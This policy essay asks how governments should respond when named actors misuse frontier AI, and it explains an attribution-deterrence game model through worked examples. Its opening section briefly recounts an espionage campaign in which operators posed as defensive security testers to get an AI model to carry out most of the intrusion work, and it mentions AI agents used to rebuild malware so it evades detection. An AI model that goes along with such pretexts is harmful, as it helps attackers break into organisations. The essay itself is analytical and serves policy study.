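# Multilateral and bilateral responses to the misuse of frontier AI by named actors

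## What is being compared

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. When a government believes that a foreign group has used one to harm its country, for example by breaking into companies, it has to decide whether to punish only that group or anyone who does the same thing. It also has to decide whether to act alone, with allies, or through a deal with the government of the country where the group works. Finally, it has to decide how much to say in public, since accusing the group publicly warns other would-be offenders but commits the government to a judgement that may turn out wrong.

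In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected a cyber espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators posed as staff of legitimate security firms running defensive tests, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. It banned the accounts, warned victims and shared what it knew with the authorities. A company can do little more than that, because sanctions and diplomatic protests are measures for states.

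Governments often do not identify a suspect. On 30 November 2026 Canada announced that over several weeks it had detected intruders in its networks who appeared to be using AI tools. It warned that it might take some web pages offline while it installed security patches. It did not say who might be responsible, according to The Epoch Times' *Canada Admits AI-Wielding Hackers Have Been Inside Its Networks For Weeks* (2026).

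The choice matters beyond the single case, according to an argument from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) argues that a government which concentrates on its most prominent adversaries encourages everyone else to attack. The paper is about cyberattacks in general and was published some years before the cases above. Whether its argument applies to AI depends on a few assumptions, and judging this requires keeping some easily confused terms apart.

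### Misuse, attribution and the tools of response

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents. It also calls the concept contentious and political, because people disagree about which outcomes are harmful. For disputes between states, it is more useful to define misuse as the deliberate use or copying of a model, against its provider's terms or the law, in a way that somebody says harms others.

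Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and biological research. Of the seven, cyber operations, influence operations and copying bear most directly on relations between states.

- A cyber operation is a break-in or an act of sabotage against computer systems. One Russian-speaking operator whom Anthropic tracked used AI agents to rebuild his malware each time a security product recognised it.
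- An influence operation is a covert attempt to sway opinion. Iranian-linked groups used AI to write political posts for accounts that posed as ordinary people in Britain, according to LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies*.
- Copying or theft gives an actor a model's abilities without the developer's consent. An intruder can steal the model's parameters outright, or a rival can train its own model on the outputs of the original, a technique called distillation. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese developers whom Anthropic accuses of copying Claude.

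Whether distillation counts as misuse is disputed. The word "frontier" also needs care, because Anthropic's record mostly concerns models a step below its most capable ones. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found none of this misuse on its Fable and Mythos-class models, which were then at the top of its range.

A named actor is a state, company, group or person whom a government or a developer publicly holds responsible for misuse, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Naming an actor depends on attribution, a probabilistic judgement about who carried out an act. Baliga and colleagues distinguish three errors in attribution. In a false alarm, the victim perceives an attack that never took place. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, but the activity was a simulated attack by hackers the Michigan Democratic Party had hired.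 In a detection failure, the victim misses a real attack. Iran blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage for the trouble with its centrifuges at Natanz, when the cause was a computer worm, Stuxnet. Misidentification means attributing a real attack to the wrong actor. In 1998 the US Department of Defense first blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, although the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

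Attackers sometimes cause misattribution deliberately by making an attack look like another actor's work, which is called a false flag. According to US authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

Retaliating against the wrong country can do more harm than the original attack. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, an essay for general readers, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) imagine Iranian operatives stealing fighter-jet plans through a server in China. The United States retaliates against China, China causes blackouts around Washington, and the United States launches a missile strike. A government that fears such an outcome will retaliate only once it is confident enough about the culprit. A would-be attacker therefore cares less than one might expect about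 how harsh the threatened penalty is, and more about whether the victim will ever become that confident.

Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty after the misuse, such as frozen assets. Doubt about who is responsible weakens the threat, because a 40 per cent chance of a penalty of 100 counts as only 40 in the offender's calculation. Deterrence by denial makes the misuse fail, or bring too little gain to be worth the trouble. It often works without identifying the culprit. For example, a patch on a Canadian government server keeps out every intruder who relies on the flaw it fixes. But denial can also target particular actors. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers could check their customers against lists of known scammers or against the Entity List, the US government's export blacklist.

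A designation adds a name to such a list. On 28 October 2026 the US Treasury designated eight North Koreans and two Russians over a scheme that places North Korean IT workers in Western companies under false identities. The measure blocks their US-linked property and generally bars Americans from dealing with them, according to CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme*. dpa-AFX's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators Of NKorean IT Worker Fraud Targeting US Businesses* adds that the networks used AI tools.

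A designation can rest on risk rather than a proven act. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department added seven entities to the Entity List, including the Singapore-based firm Megaspeed and a unit of Alibaba. It cited a "significant risk" that these entities were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Alibaba denied ever having diverted such chips, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

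In international law, a countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful step that a state may take to make another state stop a breach. For example, if one state's hackers were still inside another state's ministry networks, the victim might break into the servers used in the operation and shut them down.

### Two meanings of "multilateral"

A "multilateral" response to AI misuse can refer either to how a government sets policy towards possible offenders or to how many states take part in the response. In the first sense, a government can deter each adversary separately, as if the others' behaviour made no difference, or set its responses to all possible offenders together. The theoretical literature calls these bilateral and multilateral deterrence, but "target-by-target policy" and "all-actor policy" are harder to misread. In the second sense, a measure can come from one state, from an arrangement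 between two, or from several states at once.

The two questions are independent, which gives six combinations.

| | One state responds | Two states respond | Many states respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target-by-target policy** | The US Treasury designates ten people in the North Korean IT-worker scheme | The United States and Israel disrupt Iran's nuclear programme with cyberattacks | UN Security Council sanctions on North Korea |
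| **All-actor policy** | US licensing rules for advanced AI chips | Two powers agree to warn each other of AI incidents, whoever caused them | Five allied cyber agencies urge everyone to prepare for AI-powered attacks |

Some of these examples come from outside AI and only illustrate the kind of response that belongs in the cell. The agreement between two powers is hypothetical, although the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced with China in September 2026 could eventually serve that purpose.

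The sanctions on North Korea show that a very large coalition can run a target-by-target policy. Every UN member has to apply them, but they target one country and do not establish how the next offender will be treated. Naming more targets does not change this. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia* announced measures against an Iranian and a Russian organisation together, over interference in the 2024 US election, but propagandists in a third country could learn little from it about how Washington would treat them.

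A single state can also run an all-actor policy, and the United States has one alongside its measures against named actors. The Entity List singles out Megaspeed, while a separate US rule covers advanced AI chips made anywhere in the world. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to ship high-end chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains. The requirement applies even if nobody has accused the buyer of anything. This is an imperfect example of an all-actor policy, because US-based companies are exempt and the rule works by denial rather than punishment.

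A multilateral response can also address all actors rather than named ones. In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly called for preparations against attacks that use frontier models (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). Concern about China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in particular prompted the call, but better defences also stop attackers from elsewhere.

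The game-theoretic argument for "multilateral deterrence" by Baliga and colleagues models one defender facing several attackers, so it is not an argument for coalitions. They object to the US Department of Defense's 2018 focus on "particularly China and Russia", and to analysts who ask what would deter each adversary in isolation. One state could follow their advice without allies by committing in advance to retaliate harder after attacks with a clear author, and possibly less after ambiguous ones, whoever the suspect was. Allies may help in other ways, such as pooling evidence or closing off alternative suppliers, but those benefits need evidence of their own.

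### The claim as four premises

Alexander Wolitzky, an MIT economist who helped build the model, puts the central claim bluntly in MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*: a country whose first instinct is always to retaliate against Russia and China "gives North Korea and Iran impunity to engage in cyberattacks". The same article compares this to a river that many firms pollute, where punishing just one of them can embolden the others. Applied to AI, the claim is that singling out a few actors pushes others toward misuse. It needs four premises, and it fails if any one of them does:

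1. Attribution is imperfect.
2. Focusing on some actors weakens the response to others.
3. The others notice.
4. They then misuse AI more.

The argument applies only when governments cannot always tell who did what. Baliga and colleagues point out that with perfect attribution, an attacker faces retaliation if and only if he attacks, so a government can treat deterring each attacker as a separate problem. There is some reason to expect AI to make attribution less certain. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation. A hacktivist with stolen access keys, various criminals and a state espionage operator had each sustained campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Yet Anthropic's investigators also connected one operator to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group. Uncertainty about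 attribution clearly varies from case to case, and the argument is weaker where there is less of it.

One reason attention to one actor can weaken the response to another is that a government has a limited number of investigators and limited diplomatic capital. If it strengthens its response to a named actor by easing off on others, the pressure is diverted. If its responses to the others stay the same, the pressure is added, and limited resources give the others no new opportunity.

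The other reason is suspicion, which can shift without any change in budgets. The Epoch Times reports that Canada's cyber agency believes Beijing's hackers "almost certainly pose the greatest ongoing cyberespionage threat to Canada". An official who starts from that belief will think an ambiguous intrusion is more likely to be Chinese, and so less likely to be anyone else's. This is the route that the formal model captures. Even so, in their 2019 essay Baliga and colleagues advise pressing hardest on the adversaries who are easiest to deter, rather than spreading pressure evenly, because success there leaves the rest with fewer aggressors to hide behind.

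An opportunity for misuse affects behaviour only if someone notices it, and governments' responses are hard to interpret from outside. In the early 2000s, hackers took helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from US military networks, in a breach later called Titan Rain. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* puts the lack of retaliation down to the problem of attribution, but an observer abroad might equally have seen indifference or suspected a secret reply. More recently, a US interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but in 2026 the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. A hacking group in Iran could interpret that as leniency towards everyone or only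 towards China, or could learn nothing from it.

Last, the actors who notice have to respond by misusing AI more. Only those who already find misuse almost worth the risk will do so, because the rest would either attack whatever the penalty or never attack at all. Evidence of this response is easy to misread, since misuse can also spread for reasons unrelated to punishment. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a method in which AI agents run most of an intrusion. It later found that the method had reached every class of actor it investigated, helped by tools that anyone can download. If Iranian or North Korean misuse rose after a crackdown on Chinese companies, wider access to such tools could explain the rise just as well. Separating the two explanations would require comparing actors who had the same tools but did not benefit equally from the government's attention being elsewhere.

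## Why one actor's aggression can encourage the others

When one actor attacks more often, the victim becomes more likely to blame that actor for the next attack, so everyone else runs less risk of punishment. Baliga and colleagues formalized this idea in a 2020 model of cyberattacks. They do not discuss AI, so applying the model to AI misuse is an inference. The mechanism depends on doubt about who attacked, whereas wider access to AI tools would increase misuse even if investigators always found the culprit.

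### The game

There is one defender and n possible attackers. With probability γ (gamma), one attacker, picked at random with equal chances, gets an opportunity to attack. For example, it might find an unpatched server that holds something it wants. It then either attacks or lets the opportunity pass. With probability 1 − γ, nobody gets an opportunity.

The defender then receives a signal, which represents all its evidence about whether an attack happened and who was behind it. The evidence might include the choice of target, the location of the servers and the style of the malicious code. One possible signal, the "null signal", means that the defender has noticed nothing unusual, and the defender never retaliates after it. After any other signal, it may retaliate against one attacker, several or none.

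An attacker gains x from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it, so an x of 0.3 means that the attack is worth three-tenths of what the attacker would lose from retaliation. An attacker can therefore count as aggressive either because it badly wants what it would steal or because retaliation would hardly hurt it. Baliga and colleagues suggest that North Korea may be more aggressive than the United States for the second reason, since it has no vulnerable technology sector for a counterattack to disrupt.

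The defender suffers a loss when someone attacks it. If it retaliates against the actual attacker, it gains a benefit y, perhaps by stopping an ongoing operation, building a reputation or satisfying public anger. Retaliating against an innocent party brings the same benefit but also a loss of 1. Because y is always below 1, the defender never gains overall from punishing an innocent party. It would also rather not be attacked than be attacked and retaliate.

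Each attacker knows its own x and the defender knows its own y, but the other actors know only how likely each value is. An attacker therefore cannot be sure which evidence will trigger retaliation, and the defender cannot be sure which opportunities an attacker will take.

The same equations that describe all-or-nothing choices also describe a defender that varies the severity of its response and attackers that vary the scale of their attacks. This makes them more applicable to real sanctions, which come in degrees.

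### How each side decides

The probability of signal s is P(s | i) when attacker i attacks and P(s | 0) when nobody does. The defender retaliates against i after signal s with probability R(i, s). The attack rate a(i) is the share of its opportunities to attack that i takes.

Lemma 1 of the paper says that attacker i attacks whenever its gain exceeds a cutoff:

cutoff of i = Σₛ (P(s | i) − P(s | 0)) × R(i, s)

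The sum runs over all signals. The cutoff is the amount by which attacking raises the risk of retaliation. The risk a state faces when it does not attack is subtracted because false alarms can still bring punishment, and punishment that would have come anyway does not deter. If a state faces retaliation 10 per cent of the time when it does not attack and 70 per cent of the time when it does, its cutoff is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

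The defender has to work out who is guilty. Write β(i, s) for the probability, given signal s, that i attacked. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives equation 3 of the paper:

β(i, s) = γ a(i) P(s | i) ÷ ( n P(s | 0) + γ Σⱼ a(j) (P(s | j) − P(s | 0)) )

The numerator measures how often actor i gets an opportunity to attack, takes it and leaves this evidence. The denominator measures how often the evidence appears, whether from an attack by anyone or from a false alarm. Both contain a factor of n, which cancels out.

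In this formula, the defender's belief depends on both the forensic evidence and how often it expects each suspect to attack. Two investigators with identical server logs can therefore reasonably reach different conclusions if they disagree about who is usually behind such attacks.

Lemma 2 turns the belief into a decision. Retaliating against i brings y for certain and costs 1 if i is innocent, which has probability 1 − β(i, s). So the defender retaliates when

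y > 1 − β(i, s)

A defender with a benefit of 0.3 has to be more than 70 per cent sure that a country is responsible before punishing it, while one with a benefit of 0.6 has to be only a little over 40 per cent sure. The second defender might even punish two countries for the same attack. The model allows this, although assuming that the benefit, y, is always below one half would rule it out.

### How suspicion of one attacker protects another

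The defender's beliefs about who attacked are enough on their own to show the effect. Suppose there are two attackers, A and B, the defender detects every attack, and the evidence names the right attacker 80 per cent of the time. In the first case, each carries out 100 attacks. The evidence points to B after 80 of B's attacks and 20 of A's, so it is right in 80 of the 100 cases where it points to B.

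Now suppose A carries out 400 attacks while B still carries out 100. The evidence points to B after 80 of B's attacks, as before, but also after 80 of A's, so evidence against B is now right only half the time. A government that insists on being 70 per cent sure would have punished B in the first case but would leave it alone in the second, although B has done nothing differently and the forensic tools are just as good. Evidence against A is now right 94 per cent of the time.

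When A becomes more aggressive, an attack that was too risky for B may become worthwhile, because a defender that sees signs of B will wonder whether they are really signs of A. Sandeep Baliga gave Kellogg Insight a deliberately unlikely example. If Russia became more aggressive, even France could hack the United States, and Americans would probably suspect Russia.

Formally, if A attacks more often and the defender adjusts its beliefs, B's best attack rate rises or stays the same (Lemma 4). This is the model's strategic complementarity, meaning that more attacks by one actor can make others want to attack more too. The effect occurs entirely through the defender's beliefs, so the attackers need not help each other, communicate or even care about each other.

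Lemma 4 takes A's behaviour as given, whereas Proposition 2 starts from its cause. Suppose A's motives strengthen, so that high gains from attacking become more likely. Then no attacker's equilibrium attack rate falls, and for each of the other attackers there is at least one signal after which retaliation against it is no more likely than before. An equilibrium here is a set of attack rates and retaliation probabilities from which nobody would gain by departing. The proof starts with everyone attacking at every opportunity, and each attacker then repeatedly cuts back to its best rate. If A's motives are stronger, everyone's rate is at least as high after every round of cuts, and therefore also where the process settles.

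The formal result is that when one actor becomes more aggressive, the others attack at least as much as before, but not necessarily more. This applies to a defender that decides case by case, because one that can commit itself in advance may offset part of the effect.

When A attacks more, B may suffer more retaliation overall, because there are more attacks for which a defender might mistakenly punish it. B cannot prevent this by behaving well, because it has no control over A. But B's decision whether to attack depends on how much an attack of its own would add to its risk of punishment, and that has gone down.

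Baliga and colleagues support the mechanism with incidents rather than statistical tests. Besides the attack on the 2018 Olympics, they cite Russian hackers who used Iranian tools, and conclude that the reputations of North Korea and Iran made attacking less risky for Russia. The incidents are good evidence that Russia wanted investigators to suspect someone else, but weaker evidence that it attacked more than it otherwise would have, which is the kind of effect Proposition 2 describes.

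### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. As before, the defender detects every attack, there are no false alarms, and the evidence points to the right attacker 80 per cent of the time. Both attackers' gains and the defender's benefit from retaliating correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the arithmetic easy. If the defender is 80 per cent sure that B is guilty, it retaliates when its benefit exceeds 0.2, which happens 80 per cent of the time. The probability of retaliation therefore equals the probability of guilt.

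If A and B attack equally often, the defender responds to an attack by B by retaliating against B with probability 0.8 when the evidence points to B, and with probability 0.2 when it points to A. The evidence points to B 80 per cent of the time and to A 20 per cent of the time, so B's total risk of retaliation is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. B attacks only when its gain exceeds 0.68, which happens in 32 per cent of its opportunities. The same calculation applies to A, so A also attacks in 32 per cent of its opportunities.

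In the next case, A's gains are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and B's are unchanged. The rates and the defender's beliefs depend on each other, so they now have to be solved together.

| | Before | After A's gains double |
|---|---|---|
| A's attack rate | 32% | 63% |
| B's attack rate | 32% | 40% |
| Probability that A is guilty when the evidence points to A | 80% | 86% |
| Probability that B is guilty when the evidence points to B | 80% | 72% |
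| Risk of retaliation if A attacks | 68% | 75% |
| Risk of retaliation if B attacks | 68% | 60% |

B's risk of retaliation is 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.14, or about 0.60, where 0.14 is the probability that B is guilty when the evidence points to A. B attacks when its gain exceeds 0.60, which gives a new attack rate of about 40 per cent. A's risk is about 0.75. Its gains now run up to 2, so they exceed 0.75 about 63 per cent of the time.

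B attacks a quarter more often than before, although its motives have not changed. The attack rate averaged over both actors rises from 32 to 51 per cent of opportunities. B accounts for about a fifth of that increase and A for the rest. A is therefore still the defender's main problem, and an analyst who looked only at the total could easily miss B's increase. B's extra attacks also encourage A slightly, because they make A a little less suspect. If B had stayed at 32 per cent, A would have attacked at about 61 per cent instead of 63.

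The example also shows how undeserved punishment can increase. A's attacks lead to mistaken retaliation against B in about 10 per cent of A's opportunities before the change and about 16 per cent after it. At the same time, B has less to fear from attacking.

The eight-point rise depends on the example's even spread of gains, so it is not an estimate for any real country. B's risk falls from 0.68 to 0.60, so only attacks with gains between these two values become worthwhile, and a real state might have many such opportunities or hardly any. Even if A attacked at every opportunity, B in this example would attack at most at about 46 per cent of its own.

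### Why the attacks do not spiral

More attacks by either A or B encourage the other to attack, but this feedback does not escalate until everyone attacks all the time. Theorem 1 shows that the model has exactly one equilibrium.

The reason is that suspicion is relative. Suppose that A and B kept their original motives but both took 64 per cent of their opportunities to attack instead of 32. They would still be equally suspect, so a signal pointing to either would still be 80 per cent reliable, and the risk of retaliation would still be 68 per cent. But they would be taking opportunities worth as little as 0.36. Any attack worth less than 0.68 would bring an expected loss, so both would cut back to 32 per cent.

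The general proof uses the same idea. It starts with two different equilibria and the attacker whose attack rate rises by the largest proportion from one to the other. Relative to the others, that attacker becomes at least as suspect as before after every signal, so it faces at least as much retaliation. It therefore has no reason to attack more, which contradicts the assumption that its rate rises. If false alarms are possible, a general increase in attacks also makes the attackers more suspect, because an apparent attack is then more likely to be real.

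Economic models of crime waves often lead to a different conclusion. In them, the absolute number of crimes matters because each additional crime takes up police time and leaves less for the next, so a city can settle at either a low or a high level of crime. This mechanism is easy to confuse with suspicion in discussions of AI misuse, because governments have limited numbers of investigators as well as limited certainty, but the two lead to different expectations. If suspicion is the only cause, B's attacks should fall back once A's motives return to normal, whereas if a surge of misuse overwhelms the investigators, the higher level could persist after the original cause has gone.

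Equilibrium also narrows the gap between the attack rates of aggressive and mild attackers, as Proposition 4 shows. In the worked example, if A and B had both kept the old cutoff of 0.68 after A's gains doubled, A would have attacked at a rate of 66 per cent and B at 32, a gap of 34 points. The actual gap is 23 points because A, who is now more suspect, attacks only for gains above 0.75, while B accepts smaller gains than before.

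This is why a defender cannot ignore the milder attacker. If the defender assumed that A was behind every attack, B could attack whenever it liked without risk, and the assumption would soon be false. An observer who saw B attack fairly often might also overestimate B's hostility, when A's reputation explained much of B's behavior.

Unlike Proposition 2, Proposition 4 requires the defender to be equally good at detecting and identifying everyone's attacks. Otherwise, a more aggressive attacker that was also harder to trace might face less retaliation than a milder one. This condition is doubtful for AI misuse, because a developer can observe how customers use a model on its own servers but not how someone uses an open-weight model at home.

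### What happens when the assumptions change

The model has a single defender, but governments often respond to cyberattacks alongside allies. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø 2026) studies a coalition whose members vote on whether to retaliate against an adversary, each relying on its own imperfect evidence. A lenient voting rule makes the coalition more likely to retaliate after a real attack, but also more likely to retaliate by mistake.

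Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes of four members under 14 sets of assumptions about how good their information was. Each scheme's score was the probability that it would give a real attack more votes than a false alarm, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Equal votes scored 0.93 on average. Leaving the decision to one member scored worst, at 0.72. With equal votes, the best threshold was usually two votes out of four, which Aambø calls majority rule although it is only half. When one case with near-random evidence is excluded, this threshold led to retaliation after 92 per cent of real attacks and 12 per cent of false alarms.

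These stylised simulations assume that members vote honestly and make mistakes independently, and both assumptions favour the coalition. Aambø concedes that independence is highly unlikely in practice, since allies share intelligence and influence one another. If all four members relied on the same faulty report, their combined vote would be little more reliable than a single member's.

This model also has only one adversary, so it cannot show whether a coalition stops A's aggression from encouraging B. The worked example suggests that a coalition reduces attacks but leaves the encouragement as strong as before. If three allies each identify the attacker correctly 80 per cent of the time, make independent mistakes and act together on the majority verdict, their joint accuracy is about 90 per cent. With the original motives, A and B then each attack at 19 per cent of opportunities instead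 of 32. When A's gains double, B's rate still rises to 27 per cent.

A state can also be both an attacker and a victim, which the model leaves out. Baliga and colleagues describe a case in which B attacks A, and A wrongly retaliates against C. If C identifies A as its attacker, it may strike back, and the conflict spreads. If C cannot tell who attacked it, it may do nothing, so they suggest that uncertainty about attribution could then prevent escalation.

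Baliga and colleagues also assume that a defender that knows who attacked it wants to punish the culprit, and that the punishment hurts. They do this deliberately, to set aside the older question of whether threats are credible, but that question is hard to set aside for AI misuse. When Washington held off on blacklisting DeepSeek, political drawbacks had, in the model's terms, made the benefit of retaliation too small or even negative. Sparing a known offender could encourage others indirectly. If A attacked at every opportunity because nobody ever punished it, B's attacks would more easily be blamed on A, and in the worked example B would attack at 46 per cent instead of 32.

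The mechanism works only if punishment hurts the attacker. An attacker that does not fear retaliation already attacks whenever it would gain, so a lower risk of being blamed cannot make it attack more.

A defender may also try to influence what attackers believe about its strength. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that sends an attacker unverifiable signals about its ability to retaliate. In some equilibria, this deters the attacker and leaves the defender better off. But the game has only one attacker, so the paper does not address how a warning aimed at A would affect B.

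Attackers in the 2020 model know how good the defender's evidence is and, in equilibrium, correctly anticipate how often the others attack. This is a demanding assumption for a hacking group. Discussing improvements in attribution, Baliga and colleagues argue that the same effects would arise if attackers had only imperfect knowledge of the defender's capabilities, and that complete ignorance is less realistic. That seems right, but B also needs to realise that suspicion has shifted towards A. In the worked example, if B never noticed A's new behaviour, it would keep attacking at 32 per cent, even though its real risk had fallen.

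B could also make the opposite mistake. After reading a speech about the threat from A, B might conclude that nobody was watching it and increase its attacks to 40 per cent, even though the defender's suspicions had not changed. B would then be taking bad bets, and the defender would still suffer the attacks. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) shows how conflict can arise when actors see each other's behaviour imperfectly or are unsure what the other side believes, and includes a deterrence model among its cases. This is a reason to treat the smooth adjustment in the 2020 model as an idealisation. Public accusations could matter more than the model implies, because they are one of the few things that every potential offender can see.

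Finally, the model assumes that attackers have no direct effect on one another, so B's payoff does not change when A attacks or suffers retaliation. But according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024), a review of methods for identifying sophisticated hacking groups, some groups run joint operations against the same victims, which makes it hard to tell which one was responsible.

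Direct interactions between A and B could strengthen or weaken the effect. If A shares its tools with B, B's attacks become easier to carry out, and attacks by both will rise together whatever the defender believes. But if A's attacks lead victims to fix the flaws that B planned to use, B's attacks may fall.

### From cyberattacks to AI misuse

The equations are not specific to computers. Baliga and colleagues mention counterinsurgency, where several factions might have planted the same bomb, and the soldiers without insignia who entered Ukraine in 2014. The mechanism requires several plausible culprits, evidence that does not fully distinguish between them, and a defender reluctant to punish the innocent. An AI-assisted break-in by an unknown group meets these conditions about as well as an ordinary break-in does.

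It is less clear whether AI makes the culprits harder to tell apart. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that confident attribution could become impossible, for example after sophisticated cyberattacks or the release of slow-acting biological weapons. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that AI could make attribution either harder or easier. If AI carries out more of an attack, human attackers leave fewer clues, and groups that use the same AI tools look more alike. But AI can also help investigators find patterns that people would miss, and clues such as political motives, payments and stolen data remain. The key factor in the model is how easily one suspect's attacks can be mistaken for another's, and shared tools directly affect this.

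Distillation fits the model less well. A developer that suspects a rival of copying its AI model may have little doubt about which company it is dealing with, but be unsure whether copying took place or whether it was wrong. In Equation 3, A's attack rate affects the suspicion of B only if an attack by A makes the evidence against B more likely than no attack would. If the traces of A's copying never look like traces of B's, A's behaviour drops out of the equation and B gains no cover from it. A campaign against Chinese companies accused of distillation might still encourage others for different reasons, such as a shortage of investigators, but this model would not explain that effect.

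Some punishments also differ from those in the model, where the defender retaliates because it believes an attack has taken place. A designation like Megaspeed's can rest on risk alone. Such a designation can make it harder to divert chips, but it may do little to deter misconduct, because by the logic of Lemma 1 a penalty deters only to the extent that misconduct makes the penalty more likely. A company that expects to be listed whatever it does has less reason to behave well.

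## When singling out a few actors encourages others, and when it restrains them

The US Department of Defense's 2015 cyber strategy addressed threats from major powers, minor powers and non-state groups. Its 2018 strategy concentrated on China and Russia, and Baliga and colleagues think the change was a mistake. They argue that if the United States focuses only on those two countries, other actors will attack more. The extra attacks would also make China and Russia less suspect, which would give them more opportunities to attack.

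Much of this argument depends on whether "only" means added pressure on China and Russia or pressure diverted from everyone else. Baliga and colleagues read the 2018 strategy as ranking attackers by aggressiveness and mainly threatening those at the top, but they call this "one interpretation". In their 2019 essay, they acknowledge that the National Defense Strategy, also from 2018, described North Korea and Iran as rogue nations and noted threats from non-state actors. They do not show that Washington became less willing to punish anyone. Without such a change, their own model suggests that singling out China and Russia would restrain other attackers.

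### Added and diverted pressure

Under Proposition 3 of the paper, every attacker's equilibrium attack rate falls or stays the same when the defender becomes more willing to punish, meaning that high benefits from correct retaliation become more likely. The benefit can differ from one attacker to another, as long as it does not shrink for any of them. The proposition therefore covers a government that becomes tougher on A and leaves its attitude to B unchanged.

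The same link between attackers that encouraged B in the previous section restrains it here. As A attacks less, evidence against B becomes more reliable, so the defender punishes B more often. Singling out A in this way protects the defender against both.

The proposition also implies that if the defender becomes less willing to punish B, neither A nor B attacks less, and B's extra attacks may give A cover. This result is the formal basis for the case against the 2018 strategy, but it applies only to diverted pressure. When a government becomes tougher on A and softer on B at the same time, the two changes have opposing effects, and the net result depends on which is larger.

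The worked example from the previous section can show how large each effect might be. In that example, the evidence pointed to the right attacker 80 per cent of the time, and the defender's benefit from correct retaliation ranged evenly from 0 to 1. Pressure on A increases if the benefit of punishing A ranges from 0.5 to 1 instead. The defender then always punishes A when at least half sure of A's guilt, and sometimes when less sure. Pressure on B decreases if the benefit of punishing B ranges from 0 to 0.5, because the defender then punishes B only when more than half sure of B's guilt. These numbers are again illustrative.

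| Policy | A's attack rate | B's attack rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal readiness to punish A and B | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Added pressure on A, B treated as before | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Added pressure on A, reduced pressure on B | 16% | 36% | 26% |
| Reduced pressure on B, A treated as before | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| Added pressure on A, B never punished | 22% | 100% | 61% |

With added pressure on A, B's attack rate falls from 32 to 25 per cent, although the defender has not changed its attitude to B. Evidence against B is now right 87 per cent of the time instead of 80. If officials did not notice that A had changed and went on suspecting it as much as before, B's attack rate would stay at 32 per cent.

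Partial diversion encourages B, as Baliga and colleagues would expect, but it still reduces the total. A government might reasonably accept that exchange, especially if A's attacks do more damage. In this example, the average returns to 32 per cent only when the benefit of punishing B is cut by roughly three-quarters, so that it ranges from 0 to about 0.24. That threshold is specific to the example, but the example shows that a rise in B's attacks does not prove that the policy has failed.

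Never punishing B is much worse. B then attacks at every opportunity, and accounts for so many of the attacks that evidence against A is right less than half the time. A's attack rate is 22 per cent, compared with 15 per cent under the same pressure when the defender also watches B. Baliga and colleagues warn about this outcome, in which leniency towards the minor offenders helps the major one.

Blaming the usual suspect by default can also do harm, even if the defender never decides to go easier on others. Suppose the defender punishes A after every attack, whatever the evidence. B can then attack without being punished. A never attacks in this example, because punishment is certain and would outweigh anything A could gain, so all retaliation falls on an innocent party.

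Even A's restraint in that case depends partly on a simplifying assumption. In the model, only one actor at a time has an opportunity to attack, so if A holds back, there is no attack to punish it for. In practice, B would be attacking in the same months, and A would face sanctions for B's attacks whether or not it had carried out any of its own. A would then have little reason to hold back. It is reasonable to suspect A more because A attacks more, but it is a mistake to suspect A more than its record justifies or to stop examining evidence that points elsewhere.

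### Choosing a policy in advance

A government that decides case by case considers retaliation only after an attack. It weighs the benefit of punishing the culprit against the risk of punishing someone innocent, and it ignores the effect on those still deciding whether to attack. It can take that effect into account by committing itself beforehand, for instance by publishing a doctrine and penalising commanders who depart from it.

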